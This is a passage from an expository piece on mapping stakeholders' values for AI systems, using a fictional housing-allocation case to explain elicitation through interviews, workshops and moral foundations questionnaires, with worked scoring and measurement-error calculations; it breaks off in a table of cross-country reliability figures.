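# Mapping stakeholders' values for AI systems with moral foundations surveys, interviews and workshops

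## What value mapping is and the ideas it rests on

Value mapping is a way to find out what matters to the people a technology affects and record it in a form that designers and officials can use. The resulting value map lists those people's values and the demands they make on the system, with the evidence for each entry and a note of how the entries relate to one another. The evidence comes from questionnaires, interviews and workshops. Any procedure that gets people to state or show their values is called elicitation.

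Value mapping addresses a practical problem with statements of principle for AI, which are often too vague to tell developers what to do. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 articles, published up to November 2023, on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They point out that hundreds of guidelines for AI exist and that too many of them describe values in unspecific language. Developers then have to decide for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires of their system, and they may decide differently from one project to the next. With a value map, some of that interpretation happens earlier and includes the people the system will affect.

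The finished document has several uses. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) lists some for any set of values that researchers have fitted to a particular setting: explaining the values to stakeholders, translating them into design requirements, reasoning about conflicts, and checking whether an AI system keeps to them once it is built.

### The housing office

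In an invented case, a city housing office has more applicants than homes, so it plans an AI system that reads applicants' files and ranks them. When a home falls vacant, a caseworker starts at the top of the list and makes an offer. City auditors query the system's records to check past decisions. Applicants don't use the system, and neither do the existing tenants, who will live next door to whoever moves in.

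| Who | What they ask for | What the demand rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in unsafe homes | Place people first if their present home endangers them | Danger |
| Applicants long on the list | Rank people by the years they have waited | Waiting time |
| Existing tenants | Give extra weight to people with family or work nearby | Local ties |
| Caseworkers | Let a caseworker move someone up or down the ranking | Discretion |
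| City auditors | Attach to every placement a reason that an outsider can check | Explanation |

None of these demands is unreasonable, but one line per group in the table isn't enough detail to tell which of them conflict. Demands are compatible if at least one feasible design satisfies them all. The office could deal with emergencies first and order everyone else by years waited, and the groups concerned with danger and waiting time might both accept that, depending on how strictly each meant its demand. Discretion and explanation could conflict if a caseworker thinks the whole point of discretion is not having to write everything down.

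### Value, preference, claim, stakeholder

Suppose an applicant tells an interviewer, "I'd rather you went by how bad people's homes are than by years on the list, because the mould is making my son ill, so the computer has to count his doctor's letter."

Her value is her son's health. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, broadly defines a value as what a person or group of people consider important in life, with examples that include friendship, clean air and morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, by Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), gives as current a later definition that adds "a focus on ethics and morality". The broad sense is safer for mapping, because a short wait is more a practical good than a moral one, and a map of the housing case that left it out would be useless to half the applicants.

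Her preference is a ranking of two options, with allocating homes by condition above allocating them by years waited. A neighbour might rank them the same way for a different reason, such as expecting to get a flat sooner. If the city treated the mould, it would serve the mother's value without moving her up the list, but it would do nothing for the neighbour. An official who had recorded only their preferences could not have known this.

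Her claim is that the system must count the doctor's letter. A claim is a stakeholder's demand about how a system should be built or behave, recorded with the value and the reason behind it. An engineer can check a design against "count medical evidence" but not against "health". Value specification turns a value into a claim by working out what the value means in one setting and what it requires of a system there. Most of the work of mapping goes into this step.

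The speaker is herself an indirect stakeholder. Direct stakeholders use the system (here the caseworkers and auditors), while indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. Indirect stakeholders can still have a lot to lose, as the family with the sick child does in the housing case. In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues also separate stakeholders' values from the values a project has openly committed itself to and from the designers' personal values. They cite a simulation of land use and transport whose designers leaned towards protecting the environment, although the project had committed itself to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. The team set up periodic design reviews to hold itself to that commitment. A housing map needs the same separation, because the office's wish for a cheap and quick procedure can easily get mixed in with the tenants'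 values without being identified as the office's.

### Two traditions

Moral psychologists measure people's concerns with standard scales, in which every respondent rates the same items and researchers score the answers. Liscio (2024), in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, lists the Schwartz Value Survey and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire among the existing instruments. The second is based on a theory that sorts moral concern into a few basic kinds, such as care and loyalty. With a scale, the housing office could survey thousands of people and compare caseworkers' scores with tenants', but it would not learn from the scores what any of them wanted the ranking to do.

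Value sensitive design, which researchers have developed since the mid-1990s, starts from the technology and takes account of human values throughout the design process. Friedman and colleagues divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers repeat these investigations and use each one to correct the others.

In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what exactly each of those values means. Definitions matter because a team that confused two meanings of a value would build the wrong thing. In one account of trust online, which Friedman and colleagues describe, trust is a relation between people in which you count on others not to hurt you when they have the power to. A well-known report on computer security used the same word for systems that perform as expected. Empirical investigations use any social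 science method to study the people affected, including what they do as well as what they say. Technical investigations examine which values a technology's existing mechanisms help or hinder, or how to build a mechanism that supports a value. For example, blurring the picture on an office video link gives the person on screen more privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in.

An early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, shows how the parts fit together. The researchers began by breaking informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had developed over five years from 1995. Users had gained more options, but in 1999, as in 1995, the browsers accepted every cookie by default without telling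 the user. So the team redesigned the open-source Mozilla browser to show cookies in a sidebar as sites set them. While evaluating the redesign with users, they learned that people who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them and answer automatically. They therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent.

Value mapping belongs mostly to the empirical part of this scheme, where it uses the psychologists' scales. It also requires technical work, because nobody can call two claims incompatible without knowing which designs are technically feasible.

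### What fixed lists and open questions miss

A fixed list of values makes answers comparable and spares people from having to think up their own, but it fits particular cases poorly. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a decision about green energy, in which people could weigh "security" against "self-direction", two values from a general list, or landscape preservation against energy independence. They conjecture that laypeople would find the second comparison easier and that decision-makers would learn more from it. Priorities also change with context. Someone may put freedom above safety in general but reverse the order in a pandemic. A general score also doesn't show what a person has in mind, since a tenant who scores high on loyalty may be thinking of her country or of the six households on her staircase.

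The same researchers tested part of this. Six annotators, in two groups of three, read opinions that citizens had written in consultations on Covid-19 measures and on sustainable energy. Software chose which opinions to show them, to keep the sample varied. Each group drew up a list of values for each topic. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then helped compare these lists with Schwartz's general one. The new lists were more specific to their topics and worked better for labelling opinions. The researchers also found that the result did not depend on who the annotators were, but with only two groups, I would not rely heavily on that finding.

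Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* that the citizens took only a passive part, since a small group of annotators read their comments and identified the values in them. Studies in the tradition of value sensitive design involve people actively, but usually only a few.

When asked openly what matters to them, people forget some of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to imagine choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made, and to list every objective relevant to that choice. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked which of these they had already written down. The 62 students with usable answers had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked an average of 13.6 on the master list, including 7.6 they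 had not thought of. Most of them (71%) had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one.

The students ranked forgotten items high when they had to choose, which partly answers the objection that ticking a box takes little effort and a long list invites agreement. Still, these were business students considering a school, and a housing applicant with mould on the wall may be less likely to forget what she wants. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports later experiments in which people produced more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important items were missing. For the housing office, this suggests asking openly first, so that applicants can raise what no expert put on a list, and then showing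 the list to catch what they forgot.

### Identifying, estimating, aggregating

Computer scientists who want AI systems to act on people's values call the task of finding out what those values are "value inference". In the 2023 paper, Liscio and colleagues split it into identification (finding which values are relevant in a context), estimation (finding how each stakeholder prioritises them) and aggregation (deciding which ordering should represent everyone). They call a person's priorities "value preferences". These rank values, such as safety over freedom, rather than options, so they are not preferences in the sense used for the applicant's sentence.

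Estimating people's values is difficult because their choices and stated reasons can conflict. A tenant may vote for the rule that favours local families but explain the vote only in terms of safety. Liscio built a method for surveys that collect both choices and written reasons. When the two indicated different values, the method went by the reasons. Its estimates were closer to those of human judges than estimates from choices alone or reasons alone.

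For aggregation, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give a formal account. They treat a value as a pair of functions that score, from −1 to 1, how good it is to perform an action in a given context and how good it is to refrain. A value system is a set of such values with an ordering among them. To combine the systems of *n* people, one picks the system *vs* that minimises

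(Σ d(*vs*, *vs*ᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

where *vs*ᵢ is the system of person *i*, d is a measure of distance between two systems, and *p* is a number from 1 upwards. With *p* = 1 the formula minimises total distance, and small minorities hardly affect the result. As *p* goes to infinity it minimises the distance to whoever is furthest away.

The same answers can produce a very different consensus depending on *p*. Suppose five people are asked how much weight, out of 100, the housing office should give danger relative to waiting time, and they answer 80, 80, 80, 70 and 10. With *p* = 1 the consensus is the median, 80. With *p* = 2 it is the mean, 64. With *p* at infinity it is the midpoint between the extremes, 45. Setting *p* to infinity also rewards exaggeration. If the fifth person reports 0 instead of 10, the consensus drops to 40, while the median remains 80. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*,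 Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence in real data from the European Values Study, where different ethical principles yielded different consensus systems.

People may also use one word for opposite things, and no choice of *p* solves this problem. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people connect with gun control and others with owning a gun. They warn that averaging opposed readings may produce a view that nobody holds. One remedy they suggest is to split the value into public and personal security. "Fairness" in the housing office probably needs to be split too, since to one applicant it means keeping to the queue and to another it means putting need first.

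A value map covers identification and, as far as the evidence allows, estimation, but not aggregation. The office gets the five answers and the reasons behind them, but not the 80 or the 45, because choosing between those figures requires an ethical principle that the answers do not contain.

### What people value and what is right

Suppose a careful survey establishes that nine in ten existing tenants want local ties to outweigh danger. It does not follow that the office ought to rank people that way, and a newcomer in a dangerous flat would have good reason to object. Friedman and colleagues make the general point, an old one in philosophy, that facts do not logically entail values and "is" does not imply "ought". Whether a map can help justify a decision at all is a separate question, and any answer needs a premise about what is right as well as the map.

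Keeping description and judgment apart takes some care, because judgments about what is right get into the description early. One question in a conceptual investigation is whether moral values, such as a right to privacy, should outweigh non-moral ones, such as aesthetic preferences. A researcher who drops "short waiting time" from the housing map as merely practical has answered a similar question without telling anyone. It helps a little if each entry states who holds the view. "Existing tenants hold that local ties should count for more than danger" is a finding that someone can check against the transcripts, but without its first four words it would be a position in the dispute.

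## Choosing whom to ask, and about what

The five groups in the housing office's table came from a list of roles: who applies, who makes the offer, who checks it, and who lives next door. Direct stakeholders are easy to list, since the office knows who will have a login. Indirect stakeholders are harder because, as *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out, the category in theory includes every human being. Researchers in value sensitive design have therefore narrowed it to people whom a technology affects significantly. Each researcher still decides what counts as significant, and unexamined intuitions about whom to include have done severe harm, often to communities that were already marginalised.

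*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) offers a rule for setting priorities. Designers first work out how the system would benefit or harm each group on the list, then put first the indirect stakeholders whom it affects strongly and the large groups whom it affects moderately. In the housing case, an applicant with gaps in her file because she fled a violent partner would be near the top of the list, along with thousands of existing tenants. The rule gives no way to choose between them if the budget covers only one.

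The office can find more people by following one application from the first form to moving day and noting whose work, home or records it involves. This would identify doctors who write supporting letters and, if the system learns from old files, past applicants. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. Someone who found a home through the office years ago fits that description if her file affects how the system ranks current applicants.

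Such a list soon becomes too long for one study. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, used a language model to list the stakeholders in a system that screens job candidates. It then cut the list to four to keep the survey manageable: applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the hiring company. Some cuts are unavoidable, but the office should keep the full list in the value map, with a reason for each omission. Otherwise readers could assume that an omitted group had no objections.

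### Who speaks for the absent

Some people on the list will not come to a meeting, or would not speak freely if they did. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, faced this problem in a US county where an algorithm had been ranking homeless people for housing for over two years. The system uses government records to predict three outcomes for an applicant who stays unhoused for another twelve months: more than four emergency room visits, at least one inpatient stay for mental health, and at least one jail booking. It turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which staff use to place people on waiting lists.

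The researchers recruited county workers who run the system, outside service providers whose work it affects, and people who were or had been homeless. They met each participant individually and passed on anonymised comments from the other groups. A homeless participant could therefore answer a caseworker's argument without facing someone who had influence over her housing.

Where even this is impossible, somebody has to stand in for the stakeholders. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They found that projects short of time and money rely on proxies, both human and algorithmic, and noted that some researchers have begun to generate user data with language models. A human proxy at least has some contact with the stakeholders. A support worker may know things about forty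 families that none of them would tell the office, but she has interests of her own, such as a smaller caseload.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger of contributions that must list experts and intermediaries under their real roles, so that nobody mistakes a proxy's view for that of the people affected. In the housing map, a support worker's entry would read "support worker, speaking for families in temporary accommodation", and the families' own entry would stay empty until someone had asked them.

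### A representative sample or a deliberate one

A representative sample matches the make-up of the population, so its percentages can be generalised to everyone, while a deliberate sample includes people because of what they have experienced. Delgado and colleagues trace the two approaches to different traditions. Theorists of deliberation favour random selection, to cover the range of views in the population, while participatory designers seek out the people whom a decision will affect, often from marginalised groups.

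Suppose that 1% of the city's applicants use wheelchairs. A random sample of 400 would include about four of them, too few to tell a shared view from a coincidence. The office could instead survey 60 wheelchair users and 340 others. Say that 54 of the 60 (90%) want step-free homes held back for people who need them, and so do 102 of the 340 (30%). Pooling the answers gives 156 out of 400, or 39%. But wheelchair users make up 15% of this sample and only 1% of applicants, so an estimate for all applicants has to weight each group by its real share:

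0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 30% = 30.6%

The map should include the 90% as well as the 30.6%, because the near-unanimous demand of people who cannot get into most of the flats raises the overall figure by only 0.6 of a percentage point.

Researchers usually choose interviewees deliberately. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed twelve people: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. A sample like this can reveal reasons that a survey would not have listed, but not how common those reasons are.

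### Whose priorities a survey finds

Asking different people the same questions can produce different results. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) gave the same questionnaire to three groups in the United States. A survey company recruited 743 people to match the census by gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI. The third group was 175 AI practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed more than one attention check, the groups had 516, 607 and 140 respondents, respectively.

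The survey used 12 values, taken mostly from published guidelines on AI ethics: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, dignity, solidarity, inclusiveness, sustainability and social good. Respondents first picked the five they considered most important for AI systems in general. They then read short scenarios about systems that diagnose patients, assess loan applicants, match adverts to viewers or recommend films, and rated how important particular values were in each. Finally, they chose between conflicting values, for example by saying whether developers should collect more sensitive data to make a system's predictions more accurate.

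Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When rating specific systems, they gave the values less importance on average. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance.

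Part of the gap reflects the political leanings of people who work in AI. Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public, and this accounted for about 27% of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. People who reported experience of discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than others did, so a team that guesses a group's priorities instead of asking may get them wrong.

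Crowdworkers cost less to survey than a representative sample and mostly agreed with the public, but they picked accountability less often and, in the scenarios, rated accountability, fairness, transparency and autonomy lower. A housing office whose auditors want an explanation for every placement could therefore underestimate how much the public values such explanations if it surveyed only crowdworkers.

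The office couldn't just reuse the public's answers either. Respondents preferred performance to fairness in the medical and film scenarios but the reverse for loans and adverts, and the survey didn't cover housing. It also defined a fair AI system as one that "treats all people equally". An applicant who thinks it fair to house the most endangered people first would have had to choose fairness under a definition that excluded her view. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how groups interpret the values or which other values those groups would have added.

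In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) used the same 12 values in half-hour interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. Each participant discussed three business cases that became harder in stages. In one, an AI agent assigned jobs to field workers. The interviewer then added that the assignments affected bonuses and dismissals, and later that the agent favoured men, younger workers and people without children.

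Most participants very rarely reasoned from the listed values, and many talked about the law, company policy or business practice. Roberts and Zarrin sorted the answers into three frameworks. Customer-centred answers left the decision to the client within the law, design-centred answers relied on technical safeguards and human oversight, and ethics-centred answers appealed to moral duties beyond the law. Most people kept largely to one framework, and one product manager argued from ethics in eight of the ten stages.

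No second coder checked this sorting, and 11 people are too few to generalise from. Still, the interviews raise a doubt about the earlier survey, because practitioners who can rank a list of 12 values may not use those values to decide anything at work. Caseworkers in the housing office might likewise answer every question by citing the regulations, and an interviewer would then have to ask what they think the regulations are for.

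### What to show people

Few people can say what they want from a system they can't picture, so researchers usually show them something concrete. One option is a value scenario, a story about the proposed technology in use, with direct and indirect stakeholders as its characters. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, suggest combining such scenarios with interviews, because scenarios can reveal misuse, conflicts between values and effects that take years to appear. Scenarios also introduce the writer's own worries to participants, who will talk about fraud if the housing story includes an applicant who forges a doctor's letter.

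Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, gave participants unfinished stories to complete. In one, two parents returning to work order a robot nanny online and start choosing its features. Six volunteers tried the method in interviews and writing tasks, and a group tried it in a short workshop. Interviews were good at drawing out the reasons for a choice, while people who wrote went further into its consequences. The group listed features for the shop to offer, which let members pool their values without having to agree on one robot. The values that emerged included some that appear on standard lists, such as trust, and others that arose from the childcare setting, such as keeping up a family's traditions.

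An unfinished story also influences people's answers. This one mentioned what the parents' friends had chosen, a detail Liao and Muller included to make participants think about other people's values. In another story, the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robots and migrant workers. Participants rejected the choice and proposed using people for the most expensive varieties and robots for the others. A tick-box question would not have recorded that answer.

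A wireframe, a sketch of a system's screens, gives people something definite to criticise but draws their attention to the screens. A caseworker may say where the override button should go without asking why the ranking counts years waited. Kuo and colleagues note that projects may invite people without technical training to comment on an interface but not on the underlying model or how the developers have framed the problem.

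Their own method used eight comic strips, each about one part of the system, from the framing of the problem to the handling of feedback after launch. Each strip led up to a design choice and ended at a blank panel with an open question. The researchers revealed what the county's system actually did only after the participant had responded. People could therefore propose an alternative before the existing design influenced their ideas, and could then criticise the actual design.

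### Before or after there is a model

Once a system is working, participants do not have to imagine it, and users can report faults that no scenario writer would have thought of. But by then the developers have chosen the data and the outcome to predict, and they have good reason to treat every complaint as a request for a small repair. Before a model exists, the office can still change what the ranking counts or drop the plan. Aizenberg and van den Hoven advise postponing the obvious technical solution so that people who might otherwise go unheard can influence the design. However, participants consulted this early have to imagine the system, and their picture of AI may come from films.

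The office can avoid some of this by asking about the present procedure, which people know at first hand. Aizenberg and van den Hoven distinguish an activity's goal from the practice around it. A university could automate advice on courses and still produce a suitable curriculum for each student, but it would lose the conversation in which an adviser calms an anxious student or discovers an interest she hadn't mentioned. A housing interview may be similar. The caseworker collects facts, and the applicant gets half an hour in which an official listens to her. She can say whether that matters to her without picturing any software. The office can return later with a prototype, much as Liao and Muller recommend starting with open stories and moving on to narrower ones.

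### The objection that participation is symbolic

Critics object that organisations invite people to talk and then build what they would have built anyway. Delgado and colleagues found evidence of this, as most of the projects they studied consulted people about particular details but did not let them make the key decisions. Their scale runs from consulting through including and collaborating to owning. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied it to 59 works and found a more encouraging result. Consultation was still the most common level, with 21 works, but 17 reached collaboration. According to *Co-Producing AI* (2025), stakeholders often take part in only one phase while experts keep control of defining the problem. *The Right to AI* (2025) adds that late consultation often feels tokenistic.

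Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder. People must first be well informed, then consent, and only then can they have agency, the capacity to shape the outcome. Several of their interviewees had not reached agency. A volunteer moderator knew that her work was helping to train language models, but she could stop this only by leaving her online community. A paid moderator accepted a job that recruiters called slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country.

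The researchers recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists, so their interviewees may be unhappier than most. One interviewee, who annotated mental health sessions, could turn down distressing ones and thought her work worthwhile. The complaints are also more about data work than about being consulted on a design. In the housing case, they apply most directly to past applicants, whose files the system would use and whom the office might never think to ask.

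Value mapping is a form of consultation, since the office still makes the decision, so the objection applies fully. Asking early helps because more is still undecided, although an early meeting can have as little influence as a late one. Paying people lets more of them afford to come, but it doesn't give them any influence once they are there. Ajmani and colleagues gave each interviewee $25 for about an hour. One interviewee told them that data workers skip long consent forms because "time is money", and an applicant who gives up a shift to attend a workshop is in a similar position.

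A record of what changed would at least show whether a participant had any influence. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, looks for signs that people's input altered decisions, not just proof that they were consulted. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* defines participation as documented influence that someone can link to a change in the system or its governance. One case in *Participatory AI* (2025) seems to meet that standard, since workers chose a table display over augmented reality glasses, though a record would also show that their influence was on the choice of display.

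Before the first session, the housing office can start its record by listing the decisions that are still open, such as whether to consider doctors' letters, how much a year of waiting counts towards the ranking and when a caseworker may override it. After the sessions, the office adds what people asked for, what it did and why. If its contract with the supplier has already settled these decisions, the office should tell people before they agree to attend that it is only gathering information.

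## Moral foundations questionnaires and how they are scored

Once the housing office knows whom to ask, its cheapest option is to send everyone the same questionnaire. Psychologists have used one such survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in hundreds of studies. None of its items is about housing or computers. The scores describe a person's general moral outlook, which may or may not predict her views on AI.

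### Where the foundations come from

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work long dominated the psychology of morality, treated moral thinking as reasoning about justice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this left out much of what people outside the West consider moral. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes one of his cases from India. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Brahmins there thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. To an outsider, this rule seems to protect nobody from injury or cheating. Shweder accounted for such rules by sorting moral concerns into the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity.

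Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph built moral foundations theory on this work in 2004. In their account, evolution prepared people to react quickly and emotionally to certain situations, such as a child in pain or a partner who cheats, and each culture builds its own rules on those reactions. Reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to defend the reaction. Haidt had earlier told people stories about taboo acts that did no physical harm, and some people called the acts wrong but could not explain why.

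The first questionnaire covered five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. To qualify as a foundation, a concern must come up regularly when people judge one another's conduct, trigger an automatic emotional reaction and occur in many cultures. There must also be evidence that people are born prepared for it and a plausible account of how it evolved. Theorists call care and fairness "individualising" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together.

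In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the binding foundations. In data collected from the same people over time, politics predicted later foundation scores, but the scores did not predict later politics. This points in the opposite direction from the theory, which suggests that moral intuitions shape people's politics.

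### The first questionnaire and its faults

The original questionnaire, the MFQ-1, appeared in its standard form in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation, split into two halves. In the relevance half, respondents rate how much a consideration, such as whether some people were treated differently from others, matters to them when they decide whether something is right or wrong. The scale runs from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the judgment half, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement, again from 0 to 5. One fairness statement is that it is wrong for rich children to inherit fortunes while poor children inherit nothing. A person's score for a foundation is the average of the six answers to its items.

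Two of the five MFQ-1 scales, care and fairness, have weak reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Researchers usually estimate it from how closely answers within a scale vary together, and by convention want at least 0.70. When Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-1 to 840 people in India and the United States, reliability was 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness, compared with 0.86 for purity.

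The use of two question formats also affects scores. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed five samples with 464,229 respondents in all. The statistical model fitted the answers much better once it allowed for the difference between relevance and judgment items, so part of a person's score reflects how they respond to a type of question, whatever the question is about.

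Evidence from outside the West is mixed. Researchers gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine, the five-foundation model estimated at least one correlation between two foundations above 1, which is impossible. This usually means the answers do not contain five separable concerns. However, these students saw the items in a fixed order, which may have made neighbouring answers more alike. In *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019), Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz used the short version in 30 societies and found support for five foundations, although individual items reflected them to different degrees in Western and non-Western cultures.

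Some of the wording also caused problems. One purity item mentioned God, so religious people scored higher on purity almost by definition. The fairness scale mixed the idea that everyone should get the same with the idea that people should get what they have earned.

### What the revision measures

Atari and colleagues wrote all new items for the MFQ-2. It has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, and respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). It drops the earlier relevance format and splits fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, because a person can want hard work to be rewarded and still want less inequality. A low score on one of these foundations therefore does not imply a high score on the other.

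| Foundation | What it concerns | A statement from the MFQ-2, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others physical and emotional harm | Few virtues matter more than compassion |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Equal incomes would spare society some problems |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | A pay rise should depend on effort |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Disloyalty to one's country is upsetting |
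| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and tradition | Children should learn to respect authority |
| Purity | Avoiding contamination of body and spirit | Chastity is a virtue |

The split suits the housing case, where applicants had already turned out to mean different things by "fairness". But the new equality scale is narrower than its definition. Four of its six statements are about money or income, one is about resources, and one is about sharing the rewards of joint work. An applicant who wants the same rules to apply to everyone in the queue could score low on it. The proportionality statements are about effort, merit, contribution and the punishment of cheats, and it is hard to say whether nine years on a waiting list counts as any of these. No fairness item mentions need, which is what people in dangerous flats appeal to. If their concern showed up at all, it would probably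 be under care.

Atari and colleagues started with 116 candidate statements, which they tested on 840 people in India and the United States. They kept 90 and gave these to 971 people in India, the United States and Iran. Only 100 of these people were in Iran, because sanctions prevented the researchers from paying anyone there. In a third round, with 1,549 people in the United States, Ecuador and China, they cut 71 statements to 50. Over the course of the testing, they dropped statements that nearly everyone answered alike, that duplicated others or that did not vary with the rest of their scale.

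The main study tested the 50 statements on 3,902 people in 19 more countries, about 205 in each, and kept 36 for the final version. A last group of 1,410 people, mostly Americans but with some from India and Canada, filled in both questionnaires and a set of other scales. Canada brings the total to 25 populations. Everyone took part online, so the samples leave out people who lack the schooling or internet connection to do so. A housing office may have a fair number of these people on its list.

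### Scoring one tenant

Irena, a fictional current tenant who wants the ranking to give extra weight to people with family nearby, fills in the MFQ-2. The foundations rotate in a fixed order, so statements 1, 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31 are about care, statements 2, 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 are about equality, and so on. The office averages her six answers for each foundation to get her scores.

| Foundation | Irena's six answers | Score | Score minus her overall average |
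|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | +0.97 |
| Equality | 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 | 2.17 | −1.19 |
| Proportionality | 4, 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 4.50 | +1.14 |
| Loyalty | 3, 2, 5, 3, 5, 4 | 3.67 | +0.31 |
| Authority | 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 3.33 | −0.03 |
| Purity | 2, 2, 4, 1, 3, 1 | 2.17 | −1.19 |

The last column shows each score minus 3.36, the average of her 36 answers. This step is not part of the official scoring, but it shows her priorities relative to one another and removes any habit of choosing high or low numbers. It also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel about morality in general, so the office would do best to keep both columns.

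Her loyalty score looks unremarkable because it averages two different sets of answers. She gave the three statements about her country 3, 2 and 3, an average of 2.67, and the three about her community and a sports team 5, 5 and 4, an average of 4.67. Independent researchers who tested the MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States found that loyalty to country and loyalty to one's own circle fitted the data better as two separate factors. Only the local kind matters much for a decision about who moves in next door, and the official score doesn't show it separately.

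### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that scores on a foundation have a standard deviation of 0.8 and that the scale's reliability is 0.80. The standard error of measurement, roughly the typical gap between a person's score and her true level, is then

0.8 × √(1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.36

A 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide, or 0.7 points either way, so Irena's loyalty could be anywhere from about 3.0 to 4.4. Comparing two people makes matters worse because both scores contain error. The smallest difference worth taking seriously is

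1.96 × √2 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0

A neighbour with a loyalty score of 4.5 might be no more loyal than Irena. The example uses round numbers close to what Atari and colleagues found for purity. For care, a smaller difference is enough to tell two people apart, about 0.7 with a typical standard deviation of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.90. That is still a large difference on a scale with only four points between its ends. The calculation also assumes that people would answer the same way next week, which this kind of reliability does not test.

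Group averages are more precise. For random samples of 30 caseworkers and 30 tenants, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.8 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.21, so the averages need to differ by about 0.4. The 0.8 already includes measurement error, so the formula needs no separate term for it.

If the true gap were exactly at the 0.4 threshold, a survey of this size would miss it about half the time. For an 80% chance of finding a gap, the true gap has to be nearly 0.6. The office is also comparing six foundations. If these were unrelated and the groups did not differ on any of them, the office would still have about a one in four chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A standard correction for six comparisons raises the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.55. The office therefore has good reason to keep individual profiles out of the value map and to print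 each group's size next to its average.

### When groups read the questions differently

A difference between averages means something only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. They model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × level of the foundation + error

An item's loading measures how strongly it reflects the foundation, and its intercept is the expected answer at a fixed baseline level of that foundation. For example, one purity statement compares the human body to a temple. People who know the phrase from sermons may agree with it more readily than others who care just as much about purity. If so, the item's intercept is higher for their group, which raises the group's score even though its members don't care more about purity.

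To test invariance, researchers check first whether the same items cluster together in every group, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match. Comparing averages requires all three. An exact match across 19 countries is unlikely, so Atari and colleagues used alignment, a method that allows some items to differ as long as most match. By convention, up to 25% of the parameters may differ.

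| Foundation | Average reliability over 19 countries | Intercepts that differed between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.89 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.83 | 11.4% |
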